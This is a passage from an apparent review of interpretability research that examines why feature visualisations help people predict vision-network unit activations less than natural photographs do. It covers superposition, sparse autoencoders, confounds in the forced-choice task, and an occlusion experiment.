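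To prove this, suppose the activation is 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. One function stays at 0 until $x=0.5$ and then climbs steadily to 1. Another starts climbing at $x=0$, reaches 1 at $x=0.5$ and stays there. Both have the same extremes, but at $x=0.5$ the first is 0 and the second is 1. Since the person has the same information in both cases, they must make the same prediction, which will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two functions.

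A second theorem shows that extreme images also don't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the unit's highest or lowest value. The table shows what a person would need to know about the function beforehand for the visualisations to be reliable.

| What the person already knows about the function | Can they reliably predict its values? | Can they reliably tell whether a value is closer to the highest or the lowest? |
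|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
| It can't be steeper than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It is linear and has several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear and has one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The row for linear functions with several inputs is perhaps the most surprising, because these are about the simplest functions that could describe an image. Imagine an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and two units:

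$$f(x)=0.99\,x_1+0.01\,(1-x_2)$$

$$g(x)=0.01\,x_1+0.99\,(1-x_2)$$

For both units, the best image has a white first pixel and a black second pixel, and the worst image is the reverse. But the first unit depends almost entirely on the first pixel, and the second unit on the second. If both pixels are white, the first unit's activation is 0.99 and the second's is 0.01. The visualisation shows everything that contributes to the response but not how much each part contributes. Similarly, a viewer who sees an eye surrounded by fur in a real image might not be able to tell how much each contributes.

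### Possible units and real ones

People in the main experiments predicted activations well above chance. This is consistent with the theorems, because "no" in the table means only that there is no guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues explain that people's way of reading the images happened to suit those units. For every unit it suits, there is a possible unit with the same visualisations for which it would fail.

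But misleading units may be rare even if they are possible. If most units that training produces respond more strongly the more an image resembles their visualisation, people who assume this will usually predict well, even without a guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so there is no reason to think training could never produce them. They also showed that someone with access to a network can manipulate its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. Neither point shows how often misleading units arise in ordinary training. The researchers leave that question open because answering it would require knowing much more about the kinds of function training tends to produce.

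The experiments also tested a weaker kind of prediction than the theorems cover. Participants had to choose between two photographs, and for that task the difference between $x$ and $x^{20}$ is irrelevant, because a clearer wheel means a higher activation in both cases. The two-pixel units are more of a problem, because the first responds more to an all-white image than to an all-black one and the second does the opposite, so someone who assumed the wrong unit would also choose the wrong image. Such mistakes are less likely with the photographs in the experiments, which were extreme cases, because a strongly activating photograph will often contain most of what the unit responds to.

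Real visualisations can also contain more information than the theorems assume. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make some linear functions predictable. For instance, if the regularisation penalises making a pixel brighter, the optimisation will brighten important pixels more than unimportant ones, and the image will begin to show how much each pixel matters.

The theorems also can't explain why people did better with photographs than with synthetic images, because they apply to photographs as well. Two functions can agree on their ten highest photographs and differ on the eleventh. If the lack of a guarantee held people back, it should do so with both kinds of image. The theorems are still a good reason not to treat any small set of extreme images as a complete description of a unit. For the difference between the two kinds of image, the third explanation has to rely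 on the evidence that networks process synthetic images differently.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the sanity check may explain the photographs' advantage. They could have tested this with people's scores for 84 units of InceptionV1, taken from the study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, but they used the scores to test a different prediction, that units which behave more like linear functions are easier to understand. For each unit, they started from its 20 most strongly activating photographs, optimised them further and measured how sharply the direction of the gradient changed from step to step. In a perfectly linear unit, the direction would not change at all.

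Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps were easier for people, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = .001). The correlation weakened when the researchers included later steps, and a second measure of linearity, based on how far the whole optimisation strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with people's scores (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary. The first correlation fits the idea that a peak is more informative when the function leading up to it is simple, but it doesn't test whether different processing makes visualisations less helpful. A direct test would measure how closely each inner unit's visualisation matches its top photographs in the layers below, and check whether people do better with synthetic images when the match is close. If the third explanation is right, the closeness of the match should predict these scores much better than scores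 with photographs.

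## Fourth explanation: many units have no single meaning to show

The fourth explanation is that the problem can lie in the unit itself, not only in the synthetic images or in how people and networks process them. Many units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond strongly to several unrelated things, so there is no single thing they detect that a picture could show.

A unit without a single meaning should confuse people whichever reference images they see. This explanation therefore accounts better for mistakes in general than for the extra mistakes people make with synthetic images. It can help explain those extra mistakes only if a mixture of meanings reduces the usefulness of synthetic images more than that of photographs.

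### More features than units

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) distinguishes local coding, in which a single neuron stands for each concept, from distributed coding, in which a pattern across several neurons does. Experiments on single units make sense only if networks use something close to local coding. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel state this assumption and defend it by pointing out that people predict units' responses better than chance. They add that this success doesn't exclude other kinds of coding.

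The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is any pattern the network detects, such as a cat's face. An invented example with two units and three features shows how this could work. Let $z$ stand for how strongly each feature is present:

$$a_1=z_{\text{cat}}+0.7\,z_{\text{car}}\qquad\qquad a_2=z_{\text{brick}}+0.7\,z_{\text{car}}$$

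Suppose a cat's face excites only one unit, a brick wall only a second, and the front of a car both. Later layers can distinguish all three by combining the two units' activations. They will mistake a faint cat in front of a faint brick wall for a car, because both produce the same activations. If that scene is rare, the network can represent three features with two units and make few errors. But a person who studies the first unit alone will find that it responds to both cats and cars.

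In a real layer, each feature $k$ has a direction $d_k$, a list of how much it excites each unit, and the activations are the sum

$$a=\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k\,d_k$$

with more features $m$ than units. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list two further conditions that researchers usually assume. Only a few features are active at once, and the directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so that they interfere little. Two units leave hardly any room for this, but a layer with hundreds of units has room for a great many such directions.

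A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. Its first half turns the layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its second half rebuilds the activations from that list. In a common version,

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to bring $\hat a$ as close to $a$ as possible. In the example, a perfect autoencoder would turn the activations (0.7, 0.7) into "car: 1, cat: 0, brick: 0". Researchers can then study the "car" number in place of either unit.

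### What an optimised image of a mixed unit shows

Suppose we make a feature visualisation for the first unit in the example. A cat's face gives an activation of 1, but a pattern that counted as both a cat's face and the front of a car would give 1.7. Few photographs contain such a pattern, but optimisation may still produce something like headlights surrounded by fur, which would tell a viewer little about either cats or cars. If the two patterns can't share a position, filling the whole picture with cats gives the highest average, so no cars appear. The diversity term may bring the cars back, with the drawbacks described under the second explanation.

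Photographs can show the two meanings separately. Say that 80% of a unit's strongly activating photographs show cats and 20% show cars. A viewer whose synthetic images show only cats will recognise the cats and guess when the query is a car, which gives an expected score of

$$0.8+0.2\times\tfrac12=90\%$$

If nine reference photographs are drawn at random from the same collection, the chance that none of them shows a car is $0.8^9$, or about 13%. A viewer who recognises every meaning in the references will therefore score almost 99% on average. With equal numbers of cats and cars, the two scores would be 75% and nearly 100%.

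So polysemantic units could in principle produce a gap as large as the one in the laboratory experiments. But the calculation overstates how much photographs help, because it assumes that people notice two groups among the nine pictures. Someone who expects a single common element may find none and give up. The standard task may also leave out a second meaning. If cars excite the unit only 70% as strongly as cats do, photographs of cars may never reach the top 0.2% from which the references and queries come. Not knowing that the unit responds to cars would then not lower people's scores with either kind of image.

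Neither of the two main studies sorted units by their number of meanings and compared the gap, so the evidence is only indirect. In the online study, discussed earlier, scores with the two kinds of image were weakly correlated. This suggests that the mixing of meanings in a unit either matters less than this explanation implies or affects the two kinds of image differently.

### Hand-picked and random units

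If mixed meanings cause many of the mistakes, people should do much better on units that seem to have one clear meaning. The nine hand-picked units in the first experiment of Borowski and colleagues allow a rough test. Seven came from an overview published with *Feature Visualization*, and the team chose the other two because the overview had no suitable unit for the last two modules. As reported under the first explanation, people did only slightly better on these nine units than on random ones. This suggests that random units in InceptionV1 are not much more confusing than units that look clear to an expert.

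The comparison between hand-picked and random units is weaker evidence about polysemantic units. A visualisation that shows only one of a unit's two meanings will also look clear, so some of the hand-picked units may have been polysemantic. With photographs, people already scored about 92%, which left little room for an advantage. All nine hand-picked units also belonged to the same type of branch, whereas the random ones came from all four.

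### An automated score for every unit

Nine units are too few to show how interpretability varies across a network, and testing every unit on people would cost too much. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing the roughly seven thousand units in InceptionV1 alone would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore used a calculation instead of human participants in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

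The calculation uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look that its developers fitted to people's judgements. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a query image $q$ and a group of reference images $E$. The plus and minus signs mark strongly and weakly activating images. For each trial, the probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

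where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability is high if each query looks more like the references from its own end of the range. The team fitted the one free number, $\alpha$, to people's scores for 5% of the units in the earlier dataset. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials, here with photographs as references.

Across units, these scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores. The team estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82 because of noise in the human scores. They then used the measure to predict how well people would do on untested units. In each of two networks, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The predicted averages were 99% for the high group in both networks, and 63% and 59% for the low group. When 236 people did the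 task, their scores came close to these averages, and the randomly chosen units from the earlier study fell between the two groups.

The team then scored more than 70 million units from 835 networks. The networks' averages ranged only from about 80% to 91%, with InceptionV1 at the top. Scores varied much more within networks. The best units scored around 95% in almost every network, so most of the difference between networks came from their worst units. In the networks with the widest spread, the units fell into two groups. One group was similar to the units of other networks, and the other scored just above 50%, which means that even the best photographs give people almost no help with those units.

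The fourth explanation therefore probably matters more for some networks than for others. In some, a whole group of units seems to have nothing that people can recognise. In InceptionV1, which Borowski and colleagues used to measure the gap, such units must be rare, since even the 42 hardest averaged 63%.

However, a low score doesn't prove that a unit has several meanings. The calculation only compares how images look, so a unit that detects one abstract thing in many visual forms would also score badly. A polysemantic unit would score well if its top photographs all happened to show the same meaning. The study also found that units in relatively wide layers tended to score higher, as one would expect if features have to share units when there are too few of them. But this was clear only for some types of layer, and width may be correlated with other properties such as depth.

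The other finding comes from a ResNet-50 that the team scored throughout its training. The average score rose to about 93% after the first pass through the training photographs, then fell as the network became better at classifying. The researchers suspect that the network first learned simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaced them with more complex ones. If they are right, some units are hard to predict because their single meaning is complicated.

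### Learned directions in place of units

Another way to measure the cost of mixed meanings is to unmix them and test people again. Colin and colleagues did this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, which compares single units with directions learned from the whole layer. They used a method called non-negative matrix factorisation instead of a sparse autoencoder, partly because its results depend less on the settings. It approximates a table $A$ of activations, with one row per input, as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

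$$A\approx Z D^{\top},\qquad Z\ge 0,\; D\ge 0$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction, and $Z$ records how strongly each input contains it. For every unit in the study, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They found the 300 photographs that activated the unit most.
2. They learned ten directions from the activations of the unit's whole layer on these photographs.
3. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.
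4. They ranked 2,900 photographs by how strongly they activated that direction, and took the reference and query images from this ranking.

The directions mattered to the networks' decisions at least as much as the units did, so the researchers weren't replacing important units with clear but irrelevant patterns. Each participant did the standard task with photographs, for either units or directions. Of the 481 people recruited, about 130 completed each experiment successfully. For the second and third experiments, the researchers chose weakly activating references from categories similar to those of the strongly activating ones, to make it harder to answer by category alone.

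| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions | Share of mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 37% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% | 19% |

The advantage of directions was significant in all three experiments. The last column, calculated from the scores, suggests that mixed meanings account for between a fifth and somewhat over a third of the mistakes people make with photographs. The true share could be larger, because the directions may still have been partly mixed, or smaller, if the method tends to find directions that are easier for other reasons, such as corresponding to whole objects.

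To check whether unmixing was responsible, one can ask whether it helped more in a network with more mixing. Colin and colleagues measured how far each direction $d$ was spread across the $n$ units of its layer:

$$H(d)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

Here $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the entries and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is the length of the vector. The result is 1 if the direction coincides with a single unit and 0 if it involves all units equally. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet-50's features were more spread out across units. In the two comparable experiments, using directions instead of units raised scores by about nine points for ResNet-50 and four for VGG16. People did significantly better on ResNet-50 than on VGG16 with directions, although ResNet-50's units had been no easier. This is what superposition predicts,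 but other differences between the two networks could also explain it.

The experiments do not show whether separating mixed meanings would reduce the advantage of photographs over synthetic images. Mixed meanings seem to lower people's scores by four to nine points with photographs. If they lower scores equally with synthetic images, separating them would raise both scores without changing the gap. Testing another group with feature visualisations of the same units and directions would have settled this.

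### Sparse autoencoders in vision networks

Results with sparse autoencoders also depend on the network. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no clear improvement when they trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of InceptionV1, where the original units already had an automated score of 91%. In a layer of ResNet-50 where the original units scored 85%, the autoencoder features scored up to 92%. This fits the other evidence that InceptionV1 had relatively little to gain from unmixing.

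*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports interpretability ratings from the research team and 16 people outside the field. For each layer, the team mixed features from sparse autoencoders with ordinary neurons, 640 in total, and hid which was which. The raters saw photographs that activated the feature or neuron, along with the most active patch and the most strongly activating class, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. Both groups found the features more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

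The raters judged how clear something seemed, without having to predict anything, and they saw no synthetic images. But the study gives useful examples of features that are hard to understand even though they aren't mixed. In the middle layers, some features responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to geometric arrangements such as vanishing points. A person could look at the photographs for a long time before noticing what they have in common.

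Researchers also can't assume that each feature a sparse autoencoder finds has a single meaning. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several standard measures of quality, including how few features are active at once and how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. They added a score for how well a language model could explain a feature and then use the explanation to predict where in a photograph the feature would be active. The standard measures didn't agree with one another or with this score. An autoencoder can therefore do well on the standard measures and still produce features that people find confusing.

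### Pointing to features and describing them

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin and colleagues tested what people understood of sparse autoencoder features in six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from unlabelled images, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. The researchers trained autoencoders on only the last layer of interest in each network, with ten times as many features as the layer had neurons. They then picked 559 varied photographs and, for each, the three features that contributed most to the network's classification. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

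For every feature, participants saw one synthetic image made with MACO, nine strongly activating photographs, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature was active. They then did one of two tasks, neither of which had the forced choice's problem of giving them a wrong option to eliminate.

In the localisation task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap of that photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share below the average value. The score is

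$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] \dfrac12+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

so a click on an average spot gets 0.5 and a click on the most active spot gets close to 1. If 70% of the pixels are below average and the participant clicks on one that beats 91% of them, the score is 0.85.

In the description task, participants wrote down what they thought the feature represented. The plausibility score used CLIP to compare each description with the most active parts of the nine photographs. Chance was 0.19, and individual descriptions scored at most about 0.35. The agreement score measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The table shows the median for each network, with localisation scores multiplied by 100, except for confidence, where it shows the average of participants' ratings from 1 to 5.

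| Network | Localisation | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People could usually point to roughly the right place, so many of these features meant something to them. But localisation scores differed by 15 points between networks, even though the researchers had treated all six the same way. If the autoencoders worked about equally well, mixed meanings can't explain this difference. Colin and colleagues suggest that the newer networks may have learned features that are useful for the task but unlike anything people look for. Confidence was again a poor guide, since people felt surest about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores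 for localisation and agreement.

Everyone saw all three kinds of image together, so the study can't show how much the synthetic images contributed. The heatmaps alone may have shown people where to click. The features also came from late in each network, and the researchers chose them because they were important to its decisions, so the scores may not apply to ordinary inner units.

The best predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features were in space. Colin and colleagues measured this by applying the formula for $H$ above to the heatmaps, with pixels in place of units. A feature active in one small spot had a value near 1, and a feature active everywhere had a value near 0. Networks with more concentrated features had higher scores for localisation (a rank correlation of 0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). A small active spot lets a viewer see which part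 of the photograph matters, while a diffuse feature requires them to work out what large and varied areas have in common.

These correlations compare averages for only six networks, so they don't establish that concentrated features are easier within a given network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had looked for such a relationship across individual units and found none. Their participants saw no heatmaps and only had to choose between two whole photographs, so knowing where a unit responds may not have helped them much. Ordinary feature visualisations could not have shown them where anyway, because they tend to repeat a pattern across the picture even if the unit responds to one small spot in photographs.

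## Fifth explanation: the test favours photographs

The test may favour photographs because its queries are photographs. Someone who has just looked at nine other photographs may be able to choose correctly by picking the query with the most similar scene. They may also rule out the wrong query by comparing it with the weakly activating references. Neither shortcut requires knowing what activates the unit. If both work better with photographs than with synthetic images, people will score higher with photographs even if they learn no more about the unit from them.

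### References and queries from one ranking

Both main studies took the strongly activating reference photographs and the correct query from the top of the same activation ranking. Borowski and colleagues used the top 110 photographs in their laboratory experiments, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the top 200 in their online study. The correct query was therefore much like a tenth reference photograph, except that it was not labelled as one.

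Such a list can be very uniform. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs and about 1,300 training photographs per class. If a unit responds mainly to one kind of object, three classes could fill all 110 places in the laboratory list, and one class could fill all 200 places in the online one.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to fish scales. Its strongly activating photographs will show fish, and its weakly activating ones will show other things, such as dogs. As with the wheels and cars under the second explanation, a participant can choose the query with the fish without noticing the scales. They call this a semantic confound, because the object's category is enough to identify the right query.

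The photographic look of the references doesn't help by itself, though, because both queries are photographs. The automated score described under the fourth explanation makes this easy to see. It depends on four similarities between queries and references, two added and two subtracted. Suppose photographs always look more similar to other photographs by some amount $c$. Then

$$(s_1+c)-(s_2+c)-(s_3+c)+(s_4+c)=s_1-s_2-s_3+s_4$$

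and the score stays the same. References can help only through something that one query shares with them and the other lacks, such as a kind of animal, a background or a range of colours. In interviews after the laboratory experiments, participants mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations, small local structures and small objects. Synthetic images can show edges and patterns too, but they often lack natural colours and backgrounds.

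The automated score compares only how images look. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel averaged the scores for each of the nine networks in the online study, and these averages had a correlation of 0.98 with the participants' averages. Someone who only matched similar pictures could therefore produce much the same results as the participants.

This doesn't prove that participants worked this way. If a unit's top photographs look alike, it is also easier to identify what they have in common, so people who understood the units would do well on the same ones. Matching pictures can also lead to the right idea about a unit. The automated score was above 50% for an untrained ResNet-50, whose units seemed to depend heavily on colour. A participant who matched the colours there would have found what the units responded to, although one who matched the fish in the fish-scales example would not.

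### The case for testing on photographs

Borowski and colleagues expected the objection that photographs have an "unfair advantage". They replied first, as mentioned under the second explanation, that people need explanations for natural inputs. They added that supporters of feature visualisation often describe its independence from natural images as a strength, because it supposedly lets the method show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, the synthetic images should have helped people at least as much as photographs did, but they helped less.

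Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel similarly defend the task by arguing that it closely mirrors how researchers study units. Researchers do look at a unit's top images and ask what the images have in common.

These are good reasons to use photographs as queries, but they don't justify choosing photographs ranked right next to the references. Experimenters could draw natural queries from another collection, or choose two queries that show the same kind of object. The results would still be about natural inputs, and participants would gain less from recognising an object such as a fish.

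The online task also differed from what researchers do in practice. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked participants which set of references fitted the query better, so that they could do the task without knowing its purpose. A researcher studying a unit usually wants a description, such as "responds to fish scales", that they can later use to explain one of the network's decisions. Participants never had to form such a description, and a wrong one ("responds to fish") would have led to the same answers. This matters less to someone who only wants to predict responses to similar photographs, because photographs do work better than feature visualisations for that purpose.

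### An attempt to match the categories

In the second experiment of *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues tried to remove the semantic confound. They looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating references and searched each unit's 400 least activating photographs for nine with the same labels. If there weren't enough, they moved up a level in WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, and searched again. After at most four rounds, they had a set for all but one unit.

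If people had relied mainly on categories, their scores should have dropped sharply. Accuracy for single units in ResNet-50 was only 2.6 points lower than in the first experiment, and accuracy for the learned directions was 1.6 points higher. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the fall is only just larger than expected by chance, and the rise could easily be due to chance.

This suggests that matching categories adds little to people's scores, but the control probably works worst for the units where it matters most. A unit that responds to fish scales will rarely have fish among its 400 least activating photographs, so the search falls back on a broader category, perhaps other animals, and participants can still tell fish from other animals at a glance. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that the control had only partly succeeded. The experiment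 also used only photographs as references, so it can't show whether matched categories would reduce the photographs' lead over synthetic images.

In the laboratory, everyone chose correctly with both photographs and synthetic images for the easiest units, such as those that contrasted dogs with humans. People can evidently recognise some categories in feature visualisations, and the overlap between references and queries then helps with both kinds of image.

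### Answering by exclusion

The second shortcut uses the weakly activating references. If a filter has negative weights for a pattern, photographs full of that pattern produce the most negative activations and rank at the bottom. The weakly activating references may then have a clearer theme than the strongly activating ones.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reproduces a trial of this kind from the online study. Colin and colleagues find it hard to say what the strongly activating photographs have in common, but the weakly activating ones make clear that the unit is not a corn detector. A participant can therefore reject the query that belongs with the corn and choose the other one, whatever it shows.

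Participants had noticed this shortcut years earlier. When Borowski and colleagues interviewed them, a few said that comparing the two groups of references was crucial, because the choice became trivial once they recognised the weakly activating query. The team varied the format in Experiment II because of these remarks.

Someone who rejects the corn has learned something true about the unit, since corn does suppress it. But people usually use feature visualisations to find out what excites a unit, and an answer reached by elimination counts as correct even if the participant has no idea what excites the unit.

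### A control with uninformative images

To measure how often exclusion works, Colin and colleagues ran the control experiment mentioned earlier, which replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. If participants could succeed only by working out what excites the unit, their accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

| Network | Participants | Trials | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
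|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% |

Accuracy was significantly above 50% for both networks, and clearly higher for ResNet-50. The intervals may be slightly too narrow, because the test treats all trials as independent although each person did 40 of them. This is unlikely to matter for ResNet-50, but it might matter for the transformer, because its accuracy was close to 50%.

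If participants either ruled out the wrong query or guessed, exclusion worked in 20% of trials for ResNet-50 and about 7% for the transformer. These figures come from trials where people had little else to go on. In an ordinary trial, people might use exclusion less, because the strongly activating references already give them the answer, or more, because a clear contrast between the two groups makes the theme of each easier to see.

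### Correcting the published scores

Subtracting these baselines from the published scores (83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer) reverses the ranking of the two networks. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this task cannot be compared across networks.

Subtraction has a drawback, however. A network with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. The usual correction for guessing avoids this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible. With $a$ for the score and $b$ for the baseline, it is

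$$k=\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

which gives

$$\frac{0.83-0.60}{0.40}=57.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.80-0.536}{0.464}=56.9\%$$

With this correction, which Colin and colleagues did not use, the two networks are practically equal. Replacing the baselines with the ends of their confidence intervals makes both results range from about 55% to 59%.

Here $k$ is the share of trials in which a participant gets the answer from the strongly activating photographs. The formula assumes that this happens equally often whether or not exclusion would also have worked. The table shows how other assumptions change the results.

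| When exclusion works | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in trials where the strongly activating photographs are enough anyway | 66% | 60% |
| Equally often in all trials | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Only in trials where the strongly activating photographs don't help | 46% | 53% |

The first row is the same as the ordinary correction with a baseline of 50%, and keeps the published order. The last row is twice the result of simple subtraction, and reverses that order. The control experiment doesn't show which row is closest to the truth, because it measures exclusion alone and not its overlap with other ways of finding the answer. It therefore gives good reason to distrust the published order, but doesn't establish the opposite one.

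The 83% is also less certain than the calculation suggests. Colin and colleagues read it off a chart, with a margin of two points, as they explain in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. When they repeated the experiment with slightly different units, they got 78.8%. Putting that figure in the formula lowers the result for ResNet-50 from 57.5% to 47%, a much larger change than the difference between the networks.

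### How much of the gap exclusion could explain

The control used only photographs, and nobody appears to have repeated it with synthetic references. The fifth explanation depends on that comparison, because exclusion can widen the gap only if it works better with photographs. There is reason to expect that it does, since a photograph of corn is easy to group with other photographs of corn, while a synthetic image that suppresses the same unit might show only rows of yellow bumps. Weakly activating references also helped more with photographs in Experiment II, which fits this expectation, but they may also have helped people interpret the strongly activating ones.

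A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. Suppose that exclusion never works with synthetic images, that it works as often with photographs as it did for ResNet-50, and that people learn equally much from the strongly activating references of either kind. If $k$ is again the share of trials in which those references tell them the answer, the photographs' lead is

$$(0.6+0.4k)-(0.5+0.5k)=0.1\,(1-k)$$

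With the values of $k$ calculated earlier for synthetic images, 64% and 44%, the lead would be 3.6 points in Experiment I and 5.6 points in Experiment II. These are about a third of the actual gaps, which were 10 and 19 points. If exclusion worked only when the strongly activating images were no help, it could add as much as 10 points in either experiment. That would account for the whole gap in Experiment I but only about half the gap in Experiment II.

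These figures depend on a baseline from a different network, and exclusion may work more or less often for InceptionV1, which Borowski and colleagues used. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because some synthetic images seem to allow exclusion.

Stronger evidence comes from the trials without weakly activating references, where participants had nothing to compare the wrong query with. They still did better with photographs than with feature visualisations, whether they saw one strongly activating image or nine. Exclusion therefore can't be the only cause of the gap, although it may help explain why the gap was larger when participants saw both strongly and weakly activating images.

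### Photographs that do not resemble the queries

People could still use the other shortcut, matching scenes, in those trials, because the strongly activating references and the correct query still came from the same end of the same ranking. This could in principle explain photographs' remaining lead. But matching scenes does not always work, since people did much better with synthetic images for the unit in the last module whose photographs seemed too varied.

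The experiment in *Feature Accentuation*, described under the first explanation, comes closest to removing the resemblance, because its queries deliberately differed from the reference photograph. People shown that single photograph were correct about 56% of the time, compared with 73% for a single photograph in the laboratory.

This difference suggests that much of a photograph's usefulness in the standard task comes from its resemblance to the correct query. But in the later experiment the right and wrong options also resembled each other, which makes any task harder, and participants saw pieces of photographs instead of whole ones. Ordinary feature visualisations might have lost as much usefulness under the same conditions, in which case photographs would still have helped more.

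## Results when the task is changed: hidden patches and harder questions

In the first laboratory experiment, people chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Photographs may have done better partly because the two queries showed different scenes, so people could match whole scenes. Using two copies of one photograph as the queries, each with a patch over a different part, prevents this.

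The five explanations predict different results for such a test. The table shows the result to expect from each one if it alone explained why the photographs did better.

| Explanation | Prediction for two copies of one photograph |
|---|---|
| People find unnatural images hard to read | Photographs keep their lead, because the synthetic images are as hard to read as before |
| The images leave out context and variety | The lead shrinks, because context no longer helps, but any part of it that comes from variety remains |
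| The network handles optimised images differently | Photographs keep their lead, because the synthetic images still show the wrong patterns |
| Many units have no single meaning | Scores are low with both kinds of image, and photographs lead only if they show more of the meanings |
| The test favours photographs | The lead disappears |

If optimisation isolates the causes of a response, synthetic images should help people predict it more than natural images do. Comments on the laboratory study prompted Zimmermann and colleagues to test this. Some came from Chris Olah, who helped develop the visualisation method.

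### How the occlusion task works

The researchers prepared the trials as follows:

1. They took 18 of the InceptionV1 units from the first laboratory experiment, two from each of the nine modules.
2. They ranked about 600,000 ImageNet training photographs by how strongly each activated the unit. The top 20 became candidates for the query, and the next ones became reference photographs.
3. They placed a square patch of 90 by 90 pixels at every possible position on the query photograph and recorded the unit's activation each time. The patch had the average colour of the pixels beneath it. Its sides were 40% as long as the picture's, so it covered 16% of the area.
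4. They kept the copy with the lowest activation and the copy with the highest.

If $x_p$ is the photograph with the patch at position $p$, the two positions are

$$p_{\text{hide}}=\arg\min_p a_u(x_p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{spare}}=\arg\max_p a_u(x_p)$$

For a unit that responds to dogs' eyes, the first patch would probably cover the eyes and the second might cover some grass. The right answer is the copy with the patch on the grass.

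Participants saw nine reference images on the left of the screen, with the uncovered photograph and its two patched copies on the right. They picked the copy they thought a machine would favour and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They got feedback during practice but not afterwards.

All the references activated the unit strongly, so participants could not reject a query for resembling a weakly activating one. The task therefore prevents both shortcuts described under the fifth explanation.

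A grey square in the middle of a photograph could also disturb the network in ways unrelated to the object it hides. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by comparing the network's five most likely classes before and after they added the patch. The two lists overlapped for 97.8% of the photographs, so the network usually still classified the picture in a similar way. However, this check is lenient, because overlapping lists can still differ a good deal.

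### Five groups of participants

Each participant saw only one kind of reference, so that other researchers could later add new kinds without repeating the whole experiment. The team collected data from 50 crowd workers for each of five conditions:

- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualisations, made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert and the diversity term.
- **Natural:** nine strongly activating photographs.
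- **Mixed:** the five most strongly activating photographs and four synthetic images.
- **Blurred:** the same nine photographs, blurred everywhere except in one square. The square had the same size as the patch, and the researchers placed it where it kept the unit's activation highest.
- **None:** no reference images.

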